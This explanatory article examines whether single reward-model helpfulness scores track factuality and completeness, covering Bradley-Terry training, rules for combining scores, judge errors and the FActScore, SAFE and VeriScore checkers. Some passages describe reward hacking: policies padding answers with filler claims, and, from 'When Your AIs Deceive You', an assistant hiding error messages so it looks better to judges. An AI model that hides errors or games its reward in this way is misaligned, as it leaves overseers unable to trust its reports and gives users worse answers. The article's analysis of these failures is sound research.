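# Do single helpfulness scores in reward models capture completeness and factuality?

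## Reward models, factuality and completeness

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Developers train language models to produce answers that score higher. The score usually represents the answer's overall quality, often called "helpfulness", and the reward model learns to assign it from many judgements about which of two answers a person or another AI system preferred. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several candidate answers, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues note in their benchmark paper, *RewardBench 2* (2025).

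An answer to a factual question can contain false statements or leave out information the asker needed. An overall helpfulness score combines both faults into a single number, along with tone, layout, length and anything else that influenced the judges. How well does that number reflect each fault, and would separate scores reflect them better?

### From pairs of answers to a score

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model (the "policy") to write answers that get high scores from the reward model. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT at the end of 2022 and is now one of several stages in training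 an assistant. Another stage uses tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. No simple program can check four paragraphs on the causes of a famine, which is one reason developers still use preference scores for such answers.

To produce one item of preference data, a labeller reads two answers to a question $x$ and picks one, which gives a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. Some interfaces offer five or eight grades, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert says developers often reduce the grade to a win or loss before training.

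The reward model is commonly a language model with one small extra layer, which turns the internal representation of question and answer into a single number $r(x,y)$. To connect such numbers with wins and losses, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one answer depend on the difference between two scores:

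$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the labeller's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If both answers have the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by one point, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and the effect is strongest for pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly.

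The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model on preference pairs as logistic regression on score differences. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preference probabilities, so a score of 3.2 means nothing on its own. Researchers therefore have to test a reward model on new pairs or by its effects on training.

More important for factuality, the loss has no term for truth. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. A false answer chosen over a worse false answer enters the data in the same form as a true answer chosen over a false one. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that labellers may also reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

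### Training a policy on the score

In the last step, the policy writes an answer to a question from a training set, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

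The first term is the average score. The second penalizes the statistical distance between the policy and its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, training can drive the policy far from the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are least reliable.

A reward model usually gives a whole answer one score, at its end. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* that one score provides little information about a long text. If one sentence in ten is false, the score doesn't show which one, or even that the problem was a false statement. The objection also applies to methods that skip the reward model, such as direct preference optimization, because they train the policy on the same preference pairs a reward model would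 learn from.

### Who judges, and how

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human labeller with an AI judge, a language model that compares or grades answers. The term comes from *Constitutional AI*, a paper by the AI company Anthropic, in which a language model picked the better of two answers using written principles. The appeal is mostly price, as Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more in 2026 and one AI judgement less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data have little noise and more bias, so their errors are systematic and easier to miss.

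Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, gave an AI judge instructions, a text and two candidate answers, and measured the probabilities that it would continue with "1" or "2". Because some judges favour a position, they repeated the query with the answers in reverse order and averaged the results. They trained a reward model on these soft labels (0.6 against 0.4, for example), then used it to train a policy. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy to the starting model 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. The figures for RLHF were 73% and 64%, and neither difference between the two methods was statistically significant.

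These judgments of overall quality show that AI labels can substitute for human ones on general preference, but they don't show whether either policy became more accurate. One of the prompts that Lee and colleagues used for summaries asked the judge to consider coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, but the label used for training was still a single preference split between "1" and "2".

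Any judge can compare two answers and pick the better one, or rate a single answer, say from 1 to 5. Developers can also train on ratings, either by pairing a highly rated answer with a lower-rated one or by using the rating itself as the reward. Lee and colleagues used ratings as the reward in one variant, where the AI judge graded each new answer from 1 to 10, so they needed no reward model.

Ratings and pairwise comparisons both have known weaknesses. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) notes that ratings can miss subtle differences and that raters use the scale differently, while comparisons are more prone to biases towards a position or longer text, and can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A). In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators graded answers from 1 to 7, once singly and once in pairs, and the implied rankings were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper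 attributes this to annotators attending to different qualities in the two settings. Ties and noise presumably account for part of the inconsistency, but a gap that large makes it hard to treat an answer's overall quality as independent of how people are asked to judge it.

The meaning of "helpfulness" also varies. In the Anthropic data that Lee and colleagues used for dialogue, labellers judged which reply was more informative and honest, so their judgments took truth into account. *LongReward* (2024), a method for training models on long documents, scores faithfulness and completeness separately, and its AI judge grades helpfulness without seeing the document.

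### True, supported, complete, detailed

Suppose someone asks for the names of the five Great Lakes of North America. The correct answer is Superior, Michigan, Huron, Erie and Ontario. Answer A names Superior, Michigan, Huron, Erie and Champlain. Answer B names only Superior and Michigan.

Each name counts as a claim, a single checkable statement. *Factuality* is the degree to which an answer's claims are true. Answer A has a factual error, since Champlain is not one of the five Great Lakes, and Answer B has none.

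*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the documents supplied with the question support an answer's claims. If the user had attached a tourist leaflet that wrongly lists Champlain, Answer A's claim about it would be faithful to the leaflet but false. A true claim can also lack any basis in the supplied text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary of it saying the regulator rejected the vaccine. That summary is both unfaithful and false. The taxonomy also notes that the field's terms overlap and shift. For example, Wu and colleagues call one of their error types factual, but their annotators checked claims against supplied passages, so it measures faithfulness.

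*Completeness* is the degree to which an answer contains the information the question calls for. Answer A includes four of the five Great Lakes, and Answer B includes two. The list of required facts is fixed for that question, but often it isn't. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which traditional dishes use a given ingredient, where a good answer names enough dishes but no particular dish is required. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a collection of 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, defines completeness differently, as addressing everything the question asks. An answer that covers each part of a question only thinly might still meet that definition.

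*Relevance* concerns whether an answer includes off-topic material. Jahan and colleagues define it as whether the answer directly addresses the question. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a question about the three most common gases in the atmosphere. Their sample answer opens with an unrequested explanation of what an atmosphere is, then wrongly lists carbon dioxide third instead of argon. That one error is both a false claim and an omission, as when Answer A lists Champlain in place of Ontario. Factuality and completeness are different attributes, but errors of this kind lower both.

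Finally, *detail* is the number of supported claims, whether or not the question calls for them. It needs its own term because an answer can gain detail without becoming more complete. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that some models padded their answers with filler, claims that evidence supports but that do not address the question. For example, Answer B could add that Superior is the largest of the lakes, that it is deeper than Michigan, and that Michigan lies wholly within the United States. These claims are all true, but the answer would still be missing three lakes.

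### Two answers and one verdict

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use a pair of measures that put numbers on the example. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports. Factual recall is the share of the needed facts that the answer covers. Their harmonic mean, F1, is high only when both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

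Amatya and colleagues describe recall at K, an easier substitute for recall that needs no list of required facts. It is the number of supported claims divided by a fixed target K, capped at 1.

| Answer | Claims | Supported claims (detail) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall at K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: four correct lakes and Champlain | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| B: two correct lakes | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
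| B with three filler claims | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 1.0 |

The padded version of B gets a perfect precision and a perfect recall at K while omitting most of what the user asked for.

Now let a labeller compare A with B and choose A. The choice may reflect A's better coverage. It may equally reflect A's length, or the fact that the question mentioned five lakes and A has five names, in which case the labeller checked nothing. Nor does it show indifference to the error. If the labeller's overall impression were a weighted sum of precision and recall, with weights $w_p$ and $w_r$, then A would win whenever

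$$0.8\,w_p + 0.8\,w_r > 1.0\,w_p + 0.4\,w_r, \quad \text{that is, whenever } w_p < 2\,w_r$$

Someone would pick B over A only if they cared about truth at least roughly twice as much as about coverage. For many purposes, such as finding a drug dosage or a legal deadline, that is the sensible choice. Chen and colleagues also give truth more weight in their scoring, which penalizes contradicting a required fact more than omitting it. But the reward model receives only the verdict that A is better, which doesn't show which difference decided it. Further comparisons can narrow down the weights if they include pairs in which one answer is more factual and the other is more complete.

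The question about single helpfulness scores therefore has three parts, and a "yes" to one does not guarantee a "yes" to the next.

1. Do overall judgements respond to factuality and completeness? With other things equal, do people and AI judges prefer the answer with fewer false claims, and the answer with fewer gaps?
2. Do reward models learn that response from the judgements? Complete answers tend to be longer, so a reward model could fit many pairs well by scoring length.
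3. Does the response survive training? A score that ranks ordinary answers correctly may still go up when the policy adds filler, or when it states a guess with more confidence.

The same three tests apply to separate scores, whether they come from a reward model with several outputs or from software that checks claims against sources. Training requires a single number, so separate scores also need a rule for combining them. For A and B, that rule has to set how many missing lakes count as much as one false lake.

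## What a single number can represent

Any rule that trades missing lakes against false ones returns one number for each answer, and a reward model with a single output could in principle return that same number. Suppose a labeller's view of quality is a fixed function $f$ of an answer's factuality $F$ and completeness $C$:

$$Q(x,y) = f\big(F(x,y),\, C(x,y)\big)$$

If the labeller's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with $Q$ as the score, a flexible enough reward model will learn $Q$ from enough comparisons, up to an additive constant for each question, without separate labels for $F$ or $C$. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trains a separate model for each attribute but concedes that, in theory, a weighted sum of rewards has no advantage over a single reward.

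So the case for separate scores has to be practical. Attribute labels may be easier to give and may yield better estimates from the same amount of data, and developers can change each attribute's weight afterwards. But separate scores don't supply missing knowledge. A model that lacks the information to determine whether Champlain is a Great Lake will score Answer A incorrectly, whether its output is labeled "helpfulness" or "factuality".

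### Rules for combining scores

Take precision as the measure of factuality and recall as the measure of completeness. Answer A (four correct lakes and Champlain) then scores 0.8 on both, and Answer B (two correct lakes) scores 1.0 and 0.4. Equal weights favour A, by 1.6 to 1.4. Weights of 0.8 on factuality and 0.2 on completeness favour B, by 0.88 to 0.80. Other scalarization rules can also go either way:

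| Rule | Formula | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | $F + C$ | 1.60 | 1.40 | A |
| Factuality-heavy weights | $0.8F + 0.2C$ | 0.80 | 0.88 | B |
| Minimum | $\min(F, C)$ | 0.80 | 0.40 | A |
| Geometric mean | $\sqrt{FC}$ | 0.80 | 0.63 | A |
| Mean minus variance | $\text{mean}(F,C) - \text{var}(F,C)$ | 0.80 | 0.61 | A |
| Threshold with diminishing returns | $u(F) + u(C)$, where $u(s) = \ln(s + 0.5)$ above 0.5 and $2(s - 0.5)$ below | 0.52 | 0.21 | A |
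| Gate | $C$ if $F = 1$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.40 | B |
| Lexicographic | compare $F$; use $C$ only to break ties | – | – | B |

Williams also lists a soft minimum, a low quantile and the median, which are more useful with a dozen attributes than with two. The choice of rule made little difference in Williams's training experiments, but the rules give different results for individual answers.

The usual criticism of weighted sums is that a high score on one attribute can offset a very low score on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two attributes and a reference answer for each. One candidate beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both attributes. The other does so with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. The sums of their Bradley-Terry scores are equal, so training on the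 sum does not favor the balanced candidate. The paper instead adds the logarithms of the probabilities. If the two judgements are independent, that sum is the log-probability that an answer beats the reference on both attributes. That probability is 0.81 for the balanced candidate and 0.45 for the other.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) adds that a sum gives full credit for improving an attribute that is already satisfactory. The paper's rule steeply penalizes shortfalls below a threshold and discounts gains above it. The table applies this rule with a threshold of 0.5.

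Strict priority goes further. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) puts correctness first in mathematics because good presentation can't make up for a wrong answer. That is reasonable when a task has one right answer. For the lakes question, though, both the gate and the lexicographic rule would rank a reply that names only Superior above Answer A, which seems too strict for most purposes.

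*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects that linear weighting limits which solutions training can find. For example, if three answers score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) on factuality and completeness, no weighted average ranks the balanced answer first, because one of the extremes always scores at least 0.5. Taking the minimum of the two scores does rank it first. Since the minimum is also one number per answer, the objection applies to weighted sums but not to single rewards in general.

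The equivalence fails for rules that apply to a policy's averages. Suppose one policy gives half its users (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), while a second policy gives everyone (0.4, 0.4). The first policy has the higher minimum of the averages, 0.5 to 0.4, but the second has the higher average of the minimums, 0.4 to 0. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a rule for ranking policies by their average rewards reduces to a single reward only if it amounts to a linear weighting.

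Whether to combine attributes before or after averaging across outcomes depends on who benefits. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) recommends combining them within each outcome first when people care about individual outcomes, as patients do about their own treatment. Someone who asks a question gets one answer and can't average it with other people's, so scoring each answer first is usually appropriate. However, a developer who wants at most 2% of all claims to be false has set a target for the average, and no fixed reward per answer expresses that exactly.

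### What separate scores add

When a labeller gives factuality a low implicit weight, differences in factuality are hard to detect from overall preferences. For example, a labeller might weight factuality at 0.2 and completeness at 0.8, and compare two equally complete answers whose factuality differs by 0.2. The overall scores differ by 0.04, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the labeller prefers the more accurate answer 51% of the time. Distinguishing 51% from chance takes about 10,000 comparisons. If the labeller judged factuality alone, the scores would differ by 0.2, the labeller would prefer the more accurate answer 55% of the time, and about 400 comparisons would be enough.

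*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) derives the general version using Fisher information, which measures how much information an observation carries about an unknown quantity. If an attribute has weight $\alpha$ in the overall judgement, then for close calls an overall comparison carries about $\alpha^2$ times as much information about that attribute as a direct comparison. With a weight of 0.2, that is one twenty-fifth as much. Even that assumes the learner knows how much the other attributes contributed, which can't be determined from a bare preference. However, direct comparisons require one label per attribute, and the calculation assumes that judges are no noisier on the narrow question than on the broad one.

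With more data, a reward model would eventually learn the labeller's weight of 0.2 on accuracy. The model should match that weight if the labeller really cares so little about accuracy, but if the low weight comes from haste or vague instructions, matching it preserves the mistake.

Separate scores also let developers change the weights without collecting new labels, although they still have to retrain the policy. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a series of policies under different weights so that users can choose among them. This helps because people find it harder to set weights for hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives, a point that *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) takes from decision analysis. Overall comparisons have the same advantage, because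 the labeller picks between two actual answers and never has to state how many omissions equal one falsehood.

Separate scores also make diagnosis easier. Answers A and B differ by 0.2 in factuality and 0.4 in completeness, but in opposite directions, so the differences partly cancel and the averages differ by only 0.1. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives this cancellation as its main objection to weighted averages and warns that it may push a policy towards safe, average answers.

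Fixed weights are also limited when many yes-or-no criteria are used to estimate one underlying quality. A criterion that nearly every answer meets may help distinguish between poor answers but is little help with good ones. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) proves that when criteria differ in the quality levels they best distinguish, no fixed set of weights extracts the most information at every level.

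### Errors the judge does not notice

So far the labeller has noticed every false claim. In the next comparison, one answer is short and accurate, and the other is longer, with more useful detail and one false claim. The detail adds 1 to the score, and the false claim subtracts 2 if the labeller notices it.

A judge who notices puts the longer answer 1 point behind and prefers it with probability $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$. A judge who misses the error puts it 1 point ahead and prefers it with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. If judges notice 30% of the time, the share of comparisons that the longer answer wins is

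$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.269 = 0.59$$

The reward model fits this preference rate with a score gap of $\ln(0.592/0.408) = +0.37$ in favour of the false answer. If judges always noticed the error, they would prefer that answer with probability 0.27, and the fitted gap would be −1. The order flips when they notice the error 50% of the time. If they notice it only 30% of the time, collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of +0.37 more precise.

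A more serious error doesn't necessarily put the accurate answer ahead. If the false claim carries a penalty of 4, the accurate answer moves ahead only when 34% of judges notice the error. That threshold never falls below 32%, however large the penalty, because a comparison records only which answer won. At a 30% noticing rate, the longer answer wins $0.7 \times 0.731 = 0.51$ of all comparisons from the judges who miss the error, so it would still win overall if the false claim were lethal. Averaging ratings instead would put the accurate answer ahead at that noticing rate with a penalty of 4, because the longer answer's average advantage would be $1 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.2$.

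Training can then magnify a slight preference. Wang and colleagues use a standard result that the ideal policy multiplies the original odds between two answers by $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$, where the gap is the difference between their reward scores and $\beta$ is the penalty strength in the training objective. For a gap of 0.37, that factor is about 1.45 when $\beta = 1$ and about 40 when $\beta = 0.1$. If the two answers began equally likely, the policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would choose the false one about 98% of the time, even though only 59% of judges preferred it.

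*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a general form of this problem, in which human judges see only part of what an AI system did. In this setting, RLHF learns how good the behaviour looks to the judges. For example, an assistant installing software can hide its error messages, and if the judges take a lack of error messages as a good sign, training rewards hiding them. The paper proves, under stated conditions, that when the resulting policy is worse than the truly best one, it inflates its apparent performance, sacrifices real performance to make a better impression, or does both.

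A judge who assumes that 40% of the additions they can't check are false would value each one at $1 - 0.4 \times 2 = 0.2$ instead of 1. This reduces the reward for padding an answer with claims, but the judge still gives 0.2 to both true and false additions when they can't tell them apart.

Judges can also miss omissions, since one who doesn't know that there are five Great Lakes may not notice that three are missing. Separate labels don't solve this by themselves, because a judge who overlooks the Champlain error will overlook it on a factuality scale too. But a direct question about accuracy may prompt the judge to look the lakes up, and if that raises the rate at which judges notice the error from 30% to 60%, the order of the answers reverses. The 30% is invented, and the real rate has to come from studies of human judges.

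### Judges who weigh the attributes differently

Judges may also notice everything and still disagree about what matters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. Examples include judges' identities and priorities and, in the previous case, whether the judge spotted the error.

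The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats an answer drawn at random from the pool, counting a comparison with itself as one half. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Predicted win rates rise with the score, so the answer that wins more often on average must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, uniformly sampled pairs and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

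Suppose 60% of judges care only about completeness, while the other 40% look at factuality first and use completeness to break ties. Answer A wins 60% of comparisons with Answer B and gets the higher reward. If we add the reply that names only Superior, the first group ranks A first, B second and the new reply third, while the second group ranks B first, the new reply second and A third.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats "Superior" only | Borda count |
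|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| "Superior" only | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.30 |

B now gets the highest reward, although no judge has changed their mind and most still prefer A to B. The credit for accuracy depends partly on which other answers happen to be in the data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the rule favours broad acceptability over depth of support. That may be a sensible compromise between judges, but the developers may not know they have adopted it.

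Comparisons also leave out how strongly each group feels. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, 60% of judges value the first option at 10 and the rest value it at 0, for an average of 6. The second option averages 2.8, and every judge values the third at 2. A majority prefers the first option to each of the others, but the second has a higher Borda count, 0.60 to 0.57. No method can fix this from comparisons alone, because judges can make the same choices with different strengths of preference. If 40% of judges reject Answer A, the data can't show whether they consider Champlain a minor flaw or a disqualifying error.

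The result is harmless when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer's value, because the ranking by Borda count then matches the ranking by average value. Unnoticed errors don't meet this condition, since they affect only the answers that contain them.

Weights that vary between questions are a problem only when they can't be inferred from the question. A reward model takes the question as input, so it can learn to weigh accuracy heavily for drug dosages and coverage heavily for gift ideas. When Siththaranjan and colleagues pooled comparisons that judged helpfulness with others that judged harmlessness, reward models could infer from the prompt which standard applied. To study hidden context, the researchers had to relabel half the data so that the prompt no longer indicated the standard. After that change, the model trained on the pooled data preferred a harmful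 reply to a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to elicit harm, compared with 4% for a model trained on harmlessness alone.

To fix this, they predicted a distribution of scores for each answer and ranked answers by the low end of that distribution, which penalizes answers that divide the judges. One version cut the rate to 13% with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This result suggests that a reward model can detect disagreement without attribute labels, although the experiment didn't test factuality.

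Even one judge can make choices that no single score reproduces. For example, three answers might score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on completeness and 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 on factuality. A judge who goes by factuality when completeness differs by 0.2 or less, and by completeness otherwise, will prefer the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. Separate scores would predict this judge's choices better, but training would still need one number for each answer, and any such numbers would contradict at least one of the three choices.

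### Stand-ins that stop tracking quality

A reward model can also predict judgements well by measuring something else. Suppose it gives 0.2 points per claim. For answers that list only correct lakes, that score equals recall, so comparing such answers would not reveal whether the model measures recall or counts claims. A policy trained on the score can then gain points without limit by adding filler, as in the padded version of Answer B.

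Scoring each attribute separately doesn't remove this risk. Recall at K, for example, is meant to measure completeness but also rewards filler. The risk depends on whether each score still measures its attribute on the answers that training produces.

Differences between excellent answers can cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. With raw Bradley-Terry scores and $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds in favour of the second answer by 10. Yet people would see little difference between the two, and the reward model probably can't detect it reliably. Their logarithmic rule reduces the factor to 1.01.

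*Rubric Curriculum RL* replaces the absolute score with an answer's win rate against other answers the policy wrote for the same question. According to the paper, an absolute score gives the policy a fixed target, and the policy can raise its score without improving quality. A win rate removes that target, but padded answers still win if the judge prefers longer ones.

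## Measuring the factuality and completeness of answers

Answers A and B were easy to score because everyone agrees on the list of Great Lakes. A one-page biography contains dozens of claims that someone has to check, and there is no official list of what it should include. Researchers have automated the checking fairly well. Omissions are harder to measure, and the usual shortcut is to count true claims instead.

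### Scoring a long answer

Most automatic measures of factuality follow the same four steps.

1. *Extract the claims.* A language model splits the answer into short statements. "Mary I, a daughter of Henry VIII, became queen in 1553" turns into "Mary I was a daughter of Henry VIII" and "Mary I became queen in 1553".
2. *Retrieve evidence.* Software searches Wikipedia or the web for text that bears on each claim.
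3. *Label each claim.* A language model reads the claim next to the evidence and labels it supported or not supported.
4. *Compute the score.* The labels yield precision, recall at K and their harmonic mean, F1 at K.

If an answer makes $N$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, precision is $S/N$ and recall at K is $S/K$, capped at 1. F1 at K is zero if no claim is supported. For a biography with 27 claims, 12 of them supported, and a target of K = 20, precision is 0.44, recall at K is 0.60 and F1 at K is 0.51. These claim counts are almost the same as the averages Amatya and colleagues found in biographies by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model.

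Sentences need to be split into individual claims because they often mix truth and error. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) found such mixtures in 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT. Marking each of those sentences right or wrong would not show which parts were true.

### What counts as a claim, and as evidence

The three best-known measures carry out these steps differently. FActScore started with biographies. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extended the approach to other topics by searching the web. VERISCORE (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapted it to answers that mix facts with advice, opinion and examples.

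| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Every short statement with one piece of information | The same, rewritten to make sense alone | Only checkable statements about one event or state |
| Evidence | The subject's Wikipedia article | Snippets from five Google searches per claim | Up to ten results from one Google search per claim |
| Irrelevant claims | Lower the score when humans check; the automatic version has no separate label | Dropped before checking | Count like any other claim |
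| Reported agreement with humans | Average score within 2 points, using the best checker for each model | 72% of claims | F1 of 0.84 on claim labels |

The definition of a claim affects the score because every claim counts equally. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's extraction step produced statements such as "3.2 is a number" and split one sentence about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims. If the evidence supports a sentence split this way, the answer gets credit several times for one fact. When three annotators compared lists of extracted claims, they preferred VeriScore's to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgements. But the test was somewhat unfair to SAFE, because the researchers left out its relevance check to save time and money, and that check might have removed some of the trivial claims.

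On five texts with 211 claims, that relevance check removed 11% of the claims, and more than half of those removed were relevant. VeriScore avoids this mistake because it doesn't check relevance, but it therefore gives full credit for filler. It also doesn't reliably remove duplicates. Amatya and colleagues found that it counted "was a community leader" twice for the same person, and two runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

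The choice of evidence involves a similar trade-off. A subject's Wikipedia article is fairly reliable but omits many true facts. A web search covers more, but short snippets can mislead. In one example from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), repetitive snippets led SAFE to accept the false claim that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations. Another checker, BAFE, made one search instead of five, processed the results more carefully and judged the claim correctly. Overall, BAFE agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did.

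A claim labeled "not supported" may still be true. When Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using search results, the evidence supported 55%, contradicted 3%, and was inconclusive for the other 42%. The researchers looked further into 15 of the inconclusive claims. They confirmed one on the full web page and found weak evidence against another, but couldn't settle the rest. VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims in the same category, so a true claim that the search results don't settle lowers an answer's score as much as a false one. Amatya and colleagues also found that changing the evidence source or filtering out irrelevant claims affected scores more than the training methods they were comparing.

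### How far to trust the labels

FActScore's error of under 2 points applies to a model's average score over many biographies, not to individual biographies. Min and colleagues paid people about $4 per biography to check biographies that three systems each wrote of 183 subjects, then compared their labels with those of several automatic checkers. The best checker for InstructGPT and ChatGPT came within 1.4 and 0.4 points of the human scores, but it was 9.9 points off for Perplexity, which used web search.

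The checker's individual decisions were also less accurate than its averages suggest. Its F1 for finding unsupported facts was 0.83 for InstructGPT, 0.71 for ChatGPT and 0.53 for Perplexity. A checker based on ChatGPT did better on individual facts, at 0.88, 0.80 and 0.66, but its averages were 5 and 7 points off for the first two systems. Most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, so they skewed its averages, while the first checker's mistakes largely cancelled out.

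An accurate average is enough to rank models, but a reward has to score each answer individually. Errors are then less likely to cancel out, and a checker that tends to accept unsupported facts will keep rewarding them. An average error of 2 points is therefore weak evidence that FActScore would make a good reward.

SAFE agreed with crowdsourced labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts. Wei and colleagues re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76, so human error explains a good part of the disagreement. But the facts all came from FActScore's biographies, as Song and colleagues point out, so the result may not carry over to history or medicine.

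In an independent check of VeriScore, two of the researchers who worked with Amatya labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims, and VeriScore agreed with them on 84% of those. When human annotators disagree this often, it is hard to expect much better from software. VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it probably understates precision.

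Cost and processing time limit how widely developers can use these checks. In 2024, Song and colleagues paid $1,038, or about $2.60 per answer, to score 400 answers with commercial models. They then trained smaller open models to do the same work without the fees, but extracting the claims from 400 answers still took about four hours on one graphics processor.

### Why recall at K measures detail

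Adding five true statements about the town where the subject was born to the earlier biography raises its supported claims from 12 out of 27 to 17 out of 32. Precision rises from 0.44 to 0.53 and recall at K from 0.60 to 0.85, which raises F1 at K from 0.51 to 0.65. The answer is no more complete, however, because the reader learns nothing more about the person.

The reason is easier to see in a single formula. As long as the answer has no more than K supported claims,

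$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{N + K}$$

Each supported claim adds 2 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which always raises the score. An unsupported claim adds 1 to the denominator only. One more claim therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is greater than half the current F1, or about 26% at a score of 0.51. Adding ten guesses, three of them supported, would raise the score from 0.51 to 0.53, even though precision would fall to 0.41. Researchers introduced F1 at K partly to discourage short, safe answers, but it can reward adding claims that are more likely to be wrong than right.

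The measure can also penalize a good short answer. Song and colleagues tested models on FreshQA, a set of questions that mostly need only brief replies. GPT-4o made 3.4 claims per answer and Claude 3 Haiku made 5.5, with K set at 4. GPT-4o had a higher share of supported claims (74.7% versus 72.7%), but Haiku received the higher VeriScore because it added background information.

K also doesn't measure how much information a question needs. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of the models they tested, which gave 32 for one set of factual prompts and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. A model's recall can therefore fall because the other models write more. When Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies with different values of K, the untrained model's F1 dropped from 0.44 at K = 5 to 0.33 at K = 29.

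Despite this, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) treats recall at K as a measure of helpfulness, meaning coverage and completeness. This is a tolerable approximation when models answer the same questions, stay on topic and have no incentive to add claims, but training gives them that incentive.

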